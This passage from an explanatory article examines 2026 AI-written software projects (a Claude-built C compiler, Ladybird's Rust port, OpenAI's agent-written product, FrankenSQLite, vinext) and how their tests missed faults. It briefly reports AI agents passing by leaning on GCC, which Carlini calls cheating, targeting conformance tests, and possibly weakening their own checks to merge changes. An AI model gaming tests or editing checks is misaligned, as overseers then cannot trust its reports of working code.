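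Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because Claude works towards passing whatever tests it is given. The first tests were existing compiler test suites, made up largely of small programs with known results. The agents could easily share this work, since each could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the kernel.

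### Finding the fault in a kernel that does not work

The kernel was a single huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes.

A failing ten-line test shows roughly where to look, but the Linux kernel has many thousands of files, and a wrong instruction in any of them can stop the machine before it prints anything. Even if a programmer can see where it stopped, the mistake may be somewhere else, because a wrong value from one file may do no harm until another file uses it.

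Carlini's solution relies on the fact that a C compiler translates each file separately, and another program, the linker, joins the results. Compilers for the same system follow common conventions, such as which processor registers hold a function's arguments, so one program can contain files from two compilers. Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

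Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and Claude's compiler gets three of them wrong. An agent that compiles the whole kernel with Claude's compiler will see whichever mistake stops the kernel first, and so will the 15 others. Now let each agent pick 64 files at random for Claude's compiler and give GCC the other 960. Each bad file has a one in sixteen chance of being among the 64, so about 18% of these mixed kernels fail. About 94% of the failing ones contain just one bad file, and six more builds are enough to find it:

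| Build | Files from Claude's compiler | Result | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 random files | Fails | 64 |
| 2 | 32 of the 64 | Works | the other 32 |
| 3 | 16 of those 32 | Fails | 16 |
| 4 | 8 of those 16 | Fails | 8 |
| 5 | 4 of those 8 | Works | the other 4 |
| 6 | 2 of those 4 | Works | the other 2 |
| 7 | 1 of those 2 | Fails | 1 |

Agents that start with different sets of 64 files may well find different bad files, so they can work on separate bugs again.

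Halving does not work if two files fail only in combination, and Carlini found pairs like this in the kernel. This could happen if the code for one file overwrites a register it should preserve. The overwrite does no harm unless the code for the other file keeps a value in that register, and GCC's version of that file might not.

Carlini found the pairs with delta debugging, a systematic way to shrink a failing case. Suppose there are eight files and the pair is 2 and 7. The kernel works when Claude's compiler builds only files 1 to 4 or only files 5 to 8, but fails when it builds all eight. The search can keep files 5 to 8 and add the others back one by one. Adding file 1 changes nothing, but adding file 2 makes the kernel fail. The search then keeps file 2 and removes files from the 5 to 8 group until only file 7 is left.

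GCC's main role here was to supply parts that were known to work, although Carlini calls it an oracle. Two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same file, and both versions can be correct, so a byte-by-byte comparison would have been useless. Instead, a build passed if the finished kernel worked. A running kernel uses only some of its code, so this method would miss a mistake in a file that the test never reached.

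### What the compiler could and could not do

The finished compiler can build a Linux kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also builds large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, which are meant to expose compiler bugs.

The 99% pass rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents had already reached it when they got stuck on the kernel. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the Opus 4.6 model that Carlini used, had also written a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real project. The suites evidently missed many faults that appeared only when compiling real programs.

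Near the end of the project, Claude often broke old features when it added new ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration and stricter rules to keep out commits that broke existing code. But when he later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes again frequently broke things that had worked.

The way the agents ran their tests may have contributed. Claude would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. With a 10% sample, an agent that breaks one test has a 10% chance of noticing, and an agent that breaks 20 has an 88% chance. Different agents got different samples, so another agent would eventually see the failure, but by then other work might depend on the faulty change.

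GCC's presence hid some of the limitations of Claude's compiler. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 KB. Claude's compiler can produce correct code for it, but the result is over 60 KB, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. Carlini describes this as cheating. Claude's own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. As long as the original program is on the machine, a new program can pass the test by using the original for work the new one should do itself. A final run on a machine without GCC would show how much is missing.

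Even with all its optimisations on, Claude's compiler produces slower code than GCC with its optimisations off. Carlini says the compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one, and that the Rust code is of reasonable quality but nowhere near an expert's.

Chris Lattner, who started the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code later that month. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation. An expert reading the code can judge its design, which the tests could not do, but can't establish that 100,000 lines are correct. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software to test its security, is uneasy about programmers releasing code that they have never personally verified.

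### Identical output in Ladybird

Kling had much more control over the code. Ladybird is a web browser with its own engine, written mostly in C++. LibJS is the part that runs JavaScript. Kling ported only the front end of LibJS, which prepares a script in three steps. The lexer splits the text into words and symbols, the parser arranges these in a syntax tree, and the bytecode generator turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. The interpreter, which carries out the instructions, stayed in C++.

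Kling (2026) writes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that, from the start, both versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical syntax trees and bytecode.

For the scripts it covers, this is a much stronger check than an ordinary test. An ordinary test of a function that adds two numbers might run it on 2 and 3 and check that the result is 5, which is little evidence that it works for other numbers. If both front ends turn the function into the same bytecode, the same interpreter will run it, and the result will be the same for every pair of numbers. The check also needs no expected value, so any script on the web can serve as a test.

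However, a check this strict also rejects harmless differences. Even the old front end's output could differ between runs, because the order in which it processed variable names could change. According to the project's commit log, which remotebranch.eu (2026) copies, Kling prepared for the comparison by making the C++ version sort the names alphabetically and always take the free register with the lowest number. The Rust version then had to reproduce such choices, including ones a programmer starting fresh would have made differently.

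Kling wrote the port with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in hundreds of small prompts. Kling chose which parts to translate and in what order, and set the style of the Rust code. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of the several months it would have taken by hand. If there were 500 prompts, each produced about 50 lines, few enough to check before writing the next prompt. One person could read all of it in about 63 hours at the usual 400 lines an hour, but Kling doesn't say whether anyone did.

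After the translation, Kling asked different AI models to look for mistakes and bad patterns, in several rounds. Unlike the separate instances of Claude in Bun's workflows, another company's model may not share Claude's misconceptions. Kling does not report what the reviewers found, so we can't tell how much using different models helped.

The port caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web in a lockstep mode where both front ends process every script and the browser aborts if their output differs.

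### What the side-by-side check missed

The lockstep mode compared less than Kling's description suggests. It compared the bytecode of top-level code, but most JavaScript on a web page is inside functions. LibJS compiles a function's body only when a script needs it, and according to a commit message on remotebranch.eu, this path "had no comparison at all". Kling extended the mode to function bodies on 1 March, six days after announcing the port.

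The gap was smaller than it sounds, because the mode had already compared the syntax trees, and the test suites had run many functions compiled by the Rust version. Kling may also have compared function bodies in some other way before the announcement. Still, mutation testing of the comparison itself, by deliberately introducing a mistake in how one version compiles function bodies, could have revealed the gap.

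Several faults were found within two days of the port entering the main code. One was a crash on some classes that contain a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The port clearly behaved differently from the original here, but the tests had apparently not covered this case.

The most instructive fault affected only speed. In JavaScript, an opening parenthesis can begin either a group, as in `(a = 1)`, or the parameters of a function, as in `(a = 1) => a`. The parser first tries to read the text as parameters. If that fails, it goes back and reads it as a group. The C++ parser recorded where the first attempt had already failed, but the port did not.

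In an expression such as `(a=(b=(c=(d=0))))`, each extra level can then double the work, because the parser reads everything inside a parenthesis twice. According to remotebranch.eu, the innermost part needs on the order of 2ⁿ passes for n levels:

| Levels | Passes over the innermost part |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion |

Both parsers eventually produce the same tree, so comparing trees doesn't detect slow parsing. Kling had checked speed separately and found no slowdown on any of the benchmarks the project tracks. But benchmarks also test only chosen inputs, and these evidently had no expressions nested deeply enough to reveal the slowdown. The port also converted a script's entire text to another encoding each time it compiled one of the script's functions, which slowed down large scripts with many functions.

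Another fault let Ladybird's garbage collector free objects that were still in use, which could crash the browser later. The collector couldn't detect references held by the Rust code, so this happened if it ran at the wrong moment during compilation. Five of the seven functions through which C++ calls the Rust compiler postponed garbage collection to prevent this, but two did not. Comparing bytecode didn't help, because the bytecode could be the same with or without this protection. An AI reviewer comparing the seven functions could have noticed the omission, but Kling's reviewers apparently missed it.

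### Old bugs, security and readability

An oracle of this kind also preserves the original's mistakes. In March, a contributor fixed a bug in the C++ bytecode generator that had made volkswagen.de go blank shortly after loading. When a function changed one of its own arguments in the middle of a calculation, the generator could use the new value where JavaScript requires the old one. This function shows the kind of fault:

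```js
function f(x) { return x + (x = 5); }
```

For `f(1)`, JavaScript reads the first `x` as 1, then changes `x` to 5, and returns 6. A generator that doesn't save the first value would return 10. The bug was older than the port, so the Rust version must have had it too if its output was identical. The lockstep mode would then have reported no difference on volkswagen.de, even though the page was broken.

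A test with a stored expected value of 6 would have caught the bug in both versions. Ordinary tests have this advantage over a comparison with the original because whoever writes them can take the right answer from the specification. Kling used both methods, which covers more than either alone, but none of the 65,359 tests had exposed this bug.

Keeping such bugs is often the right choice in a port. If the Rust version had corrected the bug, the comparison would have shown a difference, and a person would have had to find out which version was right. Many such corrections would have made real translation mistakes hard to spot. It is easier to copy the bug first and fix it later in a separate change.

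The check is weak evidence of security, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary pages never contain. *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026), published in April, describes giving Claude the browser's source code. Within a few hours, Claude found a memory bug and wrote an attack that lets a web page run other programs on the user's computer. The bug appears when a page enlarges a shared block of memory twice. Another researcher had reported a simpler form of it a few days earlier, but the repair worked only for the first enlargement.

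This bug was in C++ code that connects JavaScript to WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, so the port neither caused it nor could have fixed it. But lockstep browsing would probably have missed a bug like this in ported code too, since hardly any normal page enlarges shared memory twice.

Security also depends on what an attacker can do after finding a bug. Dang and Duong write that the same attack would have failed against Safari, which has several more layers of protection. According to Ladybird's newsletter (2026), the project confined the memory behind such arrays to one reserved region in July, so a bug there can no longer reach objects and code outside it.

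The requirement for identical output made the Rust code less readable. Kling admits that it looks translated and is not how a Rust programmer would write it. Ladybird's developers knew the C++ original, so the Rust code's similarity to it may have helped them at first, as Sumner expected at Bun. But simplifying the code in ways that changed the bytecode would have made the comparison fail, so Kling postponed much of the cleanup until the project could retire the C++ version.

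### After Ladybird deleted the original

The Rust version was the default from February, with settings to return to C++ or run both, according to Ladybird's newsletter for that month. In March the project deleted the old front end, which was about 20,000 lines of C++ according to the March newsletter.

Keeping both versions meant making every bytecode change twice. On 11 March, Kling was still adding the same optimisation to both. In April, Kling had to change only the Rust version to remove an unnecessary copying step from function calls without arguments. Other developers reduced the parser's memory use. The move to Rust also made it easy to parse scripts on several processor cores at once, since the Rust compiler prevents many of the mistakes that occur when parallel tasks share data.

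But the team could also no longer check the Rust code against the original. On 12 April, a contributor fixed a crash that could happen when LibJS converted certain text to a number while compiling a script. The Rust code split the text after two bytes to look for prefixes such as `0x`, and Rust stops the program if the split falls inside a character. The log on remotebranch.eu doesn't show whether this code came from the original port. If it did, the lockstep mode could have found the crash in February, but only if someone had run it on text that triggered the crash. Kling doesn't mention fuzzing the two front ends, which would have been a natural way to use them while both existed.

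For later work, Ladybird's developers compared their code with other programs. In March they wrote a new regular expression engine and tested it with the suites from two established engines, V8 and WebKit. Text editing was harder to check because no standard defines, for instance, how many keystrokes one "undo" should reverse. The developers ran a large editing test in other browsers and recorded the resulting text and cursor positions. These recordings are stored expected values, but they came from working programs. Fuzzing against them revealed several differences and a crash in Ladybird.

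In October the project added a just-in-time compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. According to Ladybird's October newsletter, a fuzzer ran the same scripts in this compiler and in the interpreter and compared the results. The interpreter will remain available as an oracle for longer than the C++ front end did, because the browser still needs it to start every script.

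The same month, AI agents worked directly on getting Ladybird to pass more of the Web Platform Tests, a conformance suite for browsers with over two million checks. In five days, the number of checks it passed rose by about 60,000, and it overtook a preview version of Safari. The agents were filling in missing features, so much of this is probably real progress. But because they targeted the tests, the higher score is weaker evidence of how Ladybird handles websites in general than a similar gain on held-out tests would be.

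Since June, Kling has allowed only maintainers to submit code to the browser, because a substantial patch no longer shows that its author put in much effort or acted in good faith. The maintainers themselves use AI tools every day. Kling (2026) argues in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that it doesn't matter whether someone typed the code by hand, as long as the people who introduce it understand it and take responsibility for the consequences.

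Ladybird's first alpha came out on 23 November for macOS and Linux. All its JavaScript should pass through the Rust front end, since the C++ one is gone. In *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) warns that some sites won't work, the browser will sometimes crash and there are no promises about security. It is far too early to tell how many faults the port left behind, and many crashes will have other causes because the browser has changed so much since February.

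Willison (2026) reports in *Ladybird's first alpha release* that most sites worked. One of Willison's tools failed because the browser lacked a function for background scripts, and a note in Ladybird's source code already marked that function as unfinished. Willison plans to keep Ladybird for anonymous browsing but won't use it to sign in to any sensitive account.

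## OpenAI's million-line product: changing the environment instead of the code

Carlini and Kling each had an older program to check the new code against. A small team at OpenAI had no such program when it began a new product in August 2025. The team decided to write no code by hand, so Codex wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that after five months the project had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI.

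A harness is everything around the model that shapes its work, such as tools, instructions and automatic checks. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, describes it as an attempt to make explicit what experienced developers bring to a project. When Codex failed at a task, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI looked for what was missing from the harness and had Codex add it. This became the team's normal way of working. Sumner applied the same idea for eleven days at Bun when he repaired the process there.

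### Small changes without an original

The million lines arrived in about 1,500 pull requests, or roughly 670 lines each. The average must be higher, because Codex also replaced some of its earlier code. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read a typical change in under two hours, but reading all of them would have taken 2,500 hours, the entire working time of three engineers for five months. The team had only three engineers for much of that period, so they could not read every change.

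The team made human review optional. In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space interview published in April 2026, Lopopolo says most human review now happens after the merge. He reads a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation might.

Small changes are easier to undo than a port, since a new fault probably comes from one of the last few merges. But each change can look fine while the program gets worse. If twenty pull requests each add their own date-formatting function, a reviewer who sees one diff at a time may not object to any of them.

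There was no original to consult, so people turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria. Codex checked its work against these criteria by starting a separate copy of the app for each change, operating it and reading its logs. Codex can measure, for example, whether the app starts in under 800 milliseconds. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the app working after the fix.

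Such a pair of videos is decent evidence that a repair worked, but only for the case it shows. Codex also wrote the tests, so they may be based on the same misunderstandings as the code.

### Agents that review until they agree

A pull request normally goes through a loop:

1. Codex reviews its own change.
2. It requests reviews from other agents, some of which look for specific kinds of problem.
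3. It responds to their comments and revises the code.
4. The reviews repeat until every agent reviewer is satisfied, and Codex can then merge the change itself.

At first the review loop did not always end. Lopopolo says the agent writing the code acted on every comment from the reviewers, and the new code could attract new comments.

For example, suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to good code one time in five. Three reviewers will all approve a good change in 51% of rounds (0.8³), so it needs about two rounds on average. Ten reviewers will all approve it in only 11% of rounds, which raises the average to about nine.

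The team changed the instructions for both the author and the reviewers. The author could now reject a comment or postpone the work. Reviewers had to rank problems by severity, leave out minor ones and favor merging.

These changes made the loop end sooner but made approval weaker evidence of quality. A reviewer may approve because the code is good, the author argued well, or the reviewer's instructions favour approval. Bun's reviewers, by contrast, were told to assume the code was wrong. Lopopolo does not say how many faults OpenAI's reviewers let through.

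When a person rejects a change, the team often starts over instead of repairing it. Symphony, a system the team built later to assign tasks to agents, can delete the whole change and start again. Before restarting, the engineers try to find and fix what caused the agent's mistake. Starting over is more practical here than it was at Bun because each change is small.

### Architectural rules

The team divided the app into business areas and each area into six layers, from data types to user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, and shared services such as login enter through a single interface. Codex also wrote linters, which are programs that search source code for forbidden patterns, to reject any change that breaks these rules.

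Lopopolo says a company would usually postpone such a strict structure until it had hundreds of engineers. The app has about 500 packages for a team of seven. But each engineer may direct dozens of agents, and firm boundaries keep the agents from interfering with each other's work.

Unlike ordinary linters, the team's linters also explain how to fix the problems they report. The error message goes into the agent's context, so the agent gets the relevant instruction right after breaking a rule and doesn't have to recall it from a long document.

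### From a missing timeout to an automatic check

In the interview, Lopopolo describes an alert caused by a missing timeout (a limit on how long a program waits for a reply). He had Codex add the timeout and update the team's reliability guide to require one for every network call. He says the team can use the guide to write tests and instruct review agents. When documentation isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code.

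Lopopolo doesn't show the code for this case. In TypeScript, the fault and its repair might look like this:

```ts
// may wait far too long if the server does not answer
const reply = await fetch(url);

// gives up after five seconds
const reply = await fetch(url, { signal: AbortSignal.timeout(5000) });
```

To make the rule easy to check, the team could put the repaired call into a shared function, `fetchWithTimeout`, and have a linter reject `fetch` everywhere else. The error message might read "Use fetchWithTimeout, which gives up after five seconds." Each step reaches more code than the one before:

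| Step | Code it affects |
|---|---|
| Repair the call | One call |
| Add the rule to the guide | New calls, if the agent reads and follows the guide |
| Give the rule to a review agent | New calls, if the reviewer notices the fault |
| Add the linter | Every direct use of `fetch`, old or new |

Unlike a better rule in Bun's porting guide, the linter would also find old calls with the same fault the first time it ran.

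The linter would still miss network calls that a library makes in some other way. It could also block legitimate code, since downloading a large file may take longer than five seconds. One of the interviewers raises this problem that permanent rules can have exceptions. Because Codex writes the linters, someone should test each one by breaking its rule on purpose and checking that the build fails.

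### Documentation and clean-up

The team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents load at the start of each session. The file left less room in the context window for the task, and agents couldn't tell which rules mattered most or which were out of date. It was also hard to check automatically.

The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines that point to a folder of designs, plans and known problems. Decisions made in chat or conversation have to go into this folder, because otherwise Codex can't access them. Linters check that the documents are up to date and link to each other correctly, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

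Codex also copies patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They then wrote down a few "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions and checking the format of outside data instead of guessing it. Background agents now search for violations, grade each part of the app and propose small corrections.

According to Lopopolo, a person can review most of these corrections in under a minute, and they merge automatically. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour gets through about seven lines in a minute, so either the corrections are tiny or the people approving them only skim.

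### Experiments on instruction files

More than 60,000 public repositories have an AGENTS.md file. In three experiments from 2026, researchers gave agents the same tasks with and without one.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects. The study measured time and tokens but did not test whether the code was correct.

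*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did test correctness, using four models. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real programming problems, and 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added such a file. Agents attempted every task both without a file and with one written by an AI, and they also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

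Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times in total on up to 17 tasks and scored the results with tests the agents could not see. In each run, the agent got no context file, the full file, or a set of documents to consult when needed.

| Experiment | Change in success rate | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 29%, median output down 17% |
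| Gloaguen and colleagues, AI-written file | Down 0.5% and 2% on the two sets of tasks | Cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' file | Up 2.4% | Cost up about a fifth |
| Khatri | Between 6 points down and 2 points up | Mostly unchanged |

The differences in success rate between having a file and having none are all small enough to be due to chance. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. This matters for OpenAI's team because Codex wrote the team's first AGENTS.md.

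The results on effort conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues found that the model writes less text with a file, but the cost in the other study also covers the text the model reads, and agents with a file took more steps. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total token count, including tokens the model reads, was about 1% higher with the file.

Khatri's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If a file had raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, the experiment would have had only a 57% chance of detecting it. Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked programming skill, not facts about the project. In one, the task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent only tried again after a failure.

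The files did change how agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when it was listed in the file and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude ran it 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

Gloaguen and colleagues report that general overviews of a project did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. This is a reason to doubt the value of OpenAI's short map, although the map mainly points agents to decisions and plans that they could not work out from the code.

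None of these experiments tests the main purpose of OpenAI's rules. Timeouts and boundaries between layers are supposed to keep the program reliable and manageable through thousands of changes, but a single task can pass its tests without them. For such rules, it is more useful to know how often agents follow them.

### Written instructions and enforced checks

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) compared commits by coding agents with 2,053 instructions in the projects' files. The agents followed 54% of the instructions in every relevant commit and never followed another 37%. A team that checks a few rules and finds that agents follow them all therefore learns little about whether they follow the others.

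Agents also break rules that take no skill to follow. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested an instruction to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. Across 86 tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%, depending on which of four wordings was used. At 78% compliance, 330 of OpenAI's 1,500 pull requests would break a rule that applied to all of them.

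A linter could find every one of those missing comments. A written instruction only makes the agent more likely to write the right thing, and it competes with everything else in the context window. An automated check examines the code the agent wrote, and a failed build points the agent to a particular line.

Long sessions may widen the difference. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions. The result was exploratory, but it may matter at OpenAI, where a single Codex run often lasts more than six hours.

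The same paper cites a test of ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agent only had the rules in its prompt, so the checks removed nearly two thirds of the violations.

Checks work only for rules that a program can test. A linter can check whether a call has a timeout, but not whether five seconds is a sensible limit or whether the app should make the call at all. A mistaken check can also spread a fault through the whole program, as the rule about exclusive references did in Bun.

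An agent that can edit the checks may weaken them to get its change through. Codex writes OpenAI's linters and CI configuration and often merges its own pull requests. Requiring a person to approve changes to the checks would be an easy precaution, but Lopopolo doesn't say whether OpenAI does this.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders found several of the faults in Bun because the code and its history were public. They can't inspect OpenAI's product, so the evidence for its quality comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

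Lopopolo writes that the product breaks and gets fixed, but doesn't say how often. Useful figures would include the number of alerts per week and the share of pull requests the team later reverted. The engineers already read a sample of merged code, so they could also publish how many faults they find in it.

A defect rate matters especially here because few checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes are quick to fix and waiting delays too much work, but he says the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. A person still has to approve a basic test of the app before each release. Mistakes may indeed be quick to fix if they reach only the main branch, but not if they destroy a user's data.

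In *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙玥 reports that Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, says an AI security scan checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks any change it flags.

The million lines are also a poor measure of achievement. They include documentation and internal tools, and Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries because that was easier than working around them. The total also rises with duplicate code and falls when the code is cleaned up well. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but people might have built the same product with much less code.

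Later reports also emphasise output. In the interview, Lopopolo says that engineers went from about 3.5 pull requests each per day in December to between five and ten in January, after a new model came out. *Codex 编排的开源规范* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) explains that engineers could supervise only three to five Codex sessions at once, so the team built Symphony to give every open task its own agent. Merged pull requests rose by 500% on some teams, and IT Brief UK reports that this was in the first three weeks. That figure does not show how many of the changes were useful or how many needed repair later.

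A second OpenAI team has since built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that the team used several layers of tests, reviewed pull requests in batches, and had problems including poor code and unsafe actions by agents. The method can evidently work for more than one product, but both teams had OpenAI's models and expertise.

Lopopolo doesn't expect other projects to get the same results without a similar investment. For the first six weeks or so, working through Codex was ten times slower than writing the code himself. The team also started with an empty repository, so it could design the whole program around its agents, which would be hard to do with an existing program. He says it is still unknown whether the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

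## SQLite, Next.js and a web browser: three rebuilds and what their tests left out

OpenAI's team had no older program to check its product against. Three other AI-written projects of 2026 imitated existing software: the database SQLite, the web framework Next.js, and web browsers in general. The agents wrote new designs instead of translating old code, so these were not ports, but the developers could check behaviour against an original or a public standard. Even so, the SQLite rebuild was reportedly far too slow to be useful, and the Next.js rebuild could show one user's data to another even though its tests passed.

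### A database that read every row

SQLite is a small database that programs build in to store their data. FrankenSQLite is a reimplementation in Rust. According to the README in Futhark-AS's *FrankenSQLite*, a copy of the project, it is meant to keep SQLite's file format and add two features SQLite lacks, support for several writers at once and files that repair themselves after damage.

Much of this was still a plan. According to a status note in the same README, the program kept its tables in memory and saved them to disk as one complete snapshot. The components for concurrent writing had extensive tests, but database connections did not use them yet, and such tests can all pass without the tested code handling a single user's query.

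FrankenSQLite did not port SQLite's own tests. According to its README, as quoted on Hacker News, those test scripts depend too closely on SQLite's C functions. The project instead used new tests written in Rust and compared its output with stored results from SQLite. One commenter replied that nobody has a viable replacement for SQLite without running SQLite's test suite. Another doubted that the developer had read much of the code, given the rate of commits.

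SQLite's tests are unusually thorough. Voss puts the library at 155,800 lines of C and the test code and scaffolding at 92 million. At least the SQL Logic Tests look easy to reuse, because they need only SQL text and the expected answers and don't depend on the C code. SQLite's developers use them to compare its answers to 7.2 million queries with those of other databases.

The blogger katanaquant examined an AI-written Rust version of SQLite with several hundred thousand lines of code, more than SQLite itself. It returned correct results, but katanaquant reported that a basic lookup took thousands of times as long as in SQLite. The project was probably FrankenSQLite, whose features match the description, and a Hacker News commenter on the article linked to the FrankenSQLite discussion.

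The lookup was of this kind:

```sql
CREATE TABLE users (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = 5;
```

SQLite gives every row a number and keeps the rows in a tree sorted by that number. A column with the type `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` is another name for the row number, so if `id` is such a column and a query has the condition `WHERE id = 5`, the database can go straight down the tree to row 5. The query planner, which decides how to find the rows, has to check for this case. The Rust version's planner reportedly lacked this check, so the database read every row and kept the ones whose `id` was 5.

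The cost depends on the size of the table. Suppose a database reads its tree in pages, and each page has room for 100 entries:

| Rows in the table | Pages read with the check | Pages read without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | about 10,000 |

The missing check was probably not the only problem. One commenter said that inserting 100 rows took 2.5 seconds, or 25 milliseconds per row, and inserting a row does not require this kind of search.

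A test of correctness can't detect the missing check, because an SQL query specifies only which rows to return, and both methods of finding them return the same row. For example, the sample program on the project's package page, docs.rs' *fsqlite 0.4.4*, creates almost exactly the table above, adds one user, looks that user up by `id` and checks that the name is Alice. In a table with one row, reading every row takes no longer than going straight to the right one.

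Tests normally use small tables to stay fast and to make the expected results easy to write down. Adding more such tests would not have helped much, though a very large suite might have revealed the problem by accident, because a delay of 10 milliseconds per query would add 20 hours to a run of the SQL Logic Tests.

A performance budget, which is a limit on time or work that the program must stay within for the build to pass, would have caught the fault. A test could time the same lookup in tables of 1,000 and 100,000 rows, and fail if the larger table takes more than five times as long. With the pages above, going down the tree takes two page reads in the small table and three in the large one, whereas reading every row takes about 100 times as long in the large table. Because the test compares two runs of the same program, it also works on a slow computer.

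A program that is equally slow on both tables would pass this test. To catch that, the developer could run the same commands in SQLite and set a maximum ratio between the program's time and SQLite's. Either test covers only the operations that somebody thought to include, as Kling found when Ladybird's benchmarks missed the slow parsing of nested parentheses.

Some readers thought the criticism was unfair. One Hacker News commenter wondered whether the author had asked the AI for speed, and wrote that hidden requirements are not fair. Another replied that developers normally expect some things without listing them, such as updating the tests after a change.

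If the project was FrankenSQLite, speed was a stated goal. The README describes SQLite's limit on writers as a throughput bottleneck and has a section on using the processor and disk efficiently. Yet evidently no test checked that a simple lookup was fast.

The package has since reached version 0.4.4. The documentation for that version failed to build, though the database itself may still compile. According to the package page, concurrent writers are now on by default, but the optional RaptorQ setting, named after the file-repair method, still does nothing. The page doesn't mention lookup speed.

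### vinext: merge if the tests pass

Next.js is a framework for building websites with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Its tools work best on certain hosting services, and Cloudflare, which runs a competing one, had struggled to support Next.js. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, had Claude write a replacement called vinext, which accepts the same project files but uses a different build tool, Vite.

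Cloudflare (2026) announced vinext, a rebuild of Next.js, on 24 February, eleven days after the first commit. Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, puts the cost at about $1,100 in tokens, 1/150 of the list price of the Bun port. Vinext covered 94% of the functions and settings that Next.js offers programmers, but Faulkner doesn't say how many lines Claude wrote.

The oracle was a suite of more than 1,700 small tests and 380 browser tests, some ported from the Next.js suite. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests, and the rule was "If tests pass, merge". An AI agent reviewed each pull request, and another dealt with its comments. Some pull requests were wrong, and Faulkner often had to redirect Claude. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* nevertheless reports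 Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, as saying that no human hands had been on the keyboard.

Faulkner called vinext experimental and advised caution when using it in production. The same article called it a drop-in replacement for Next.js and reported that a US government site, CIO.gov, was already using it in production.

Hacktron, which sells an AI tool for finding security holes, ran it on vinext after the announcement. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal write that they described the parts an attacker could reach and left the tool running overnight. It returned 45 findings. After removing false alarms and some minor issues, they confirmed 24 by hand. The tool rated four of these critical and seven high, though they warn that it often gets the severity wrong.

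**Another user's session.** A web server handles many requests at once, so it needs a separate record of each visitor's cookies and other details. On Cloudflare's own hosting service, vinext's way of keeping these records apart did not work, and the code fell back on one record for all requests. Suppose Alice and Bob open the same page:

| Step | What happens | Cookie in the shared record |
|---|---|---|
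| 1 | Alice's request arrives | Alice's |
| 2 | Alice's request waits for data | Alice's |
| 3 | Bob's request arrives | Bob's |
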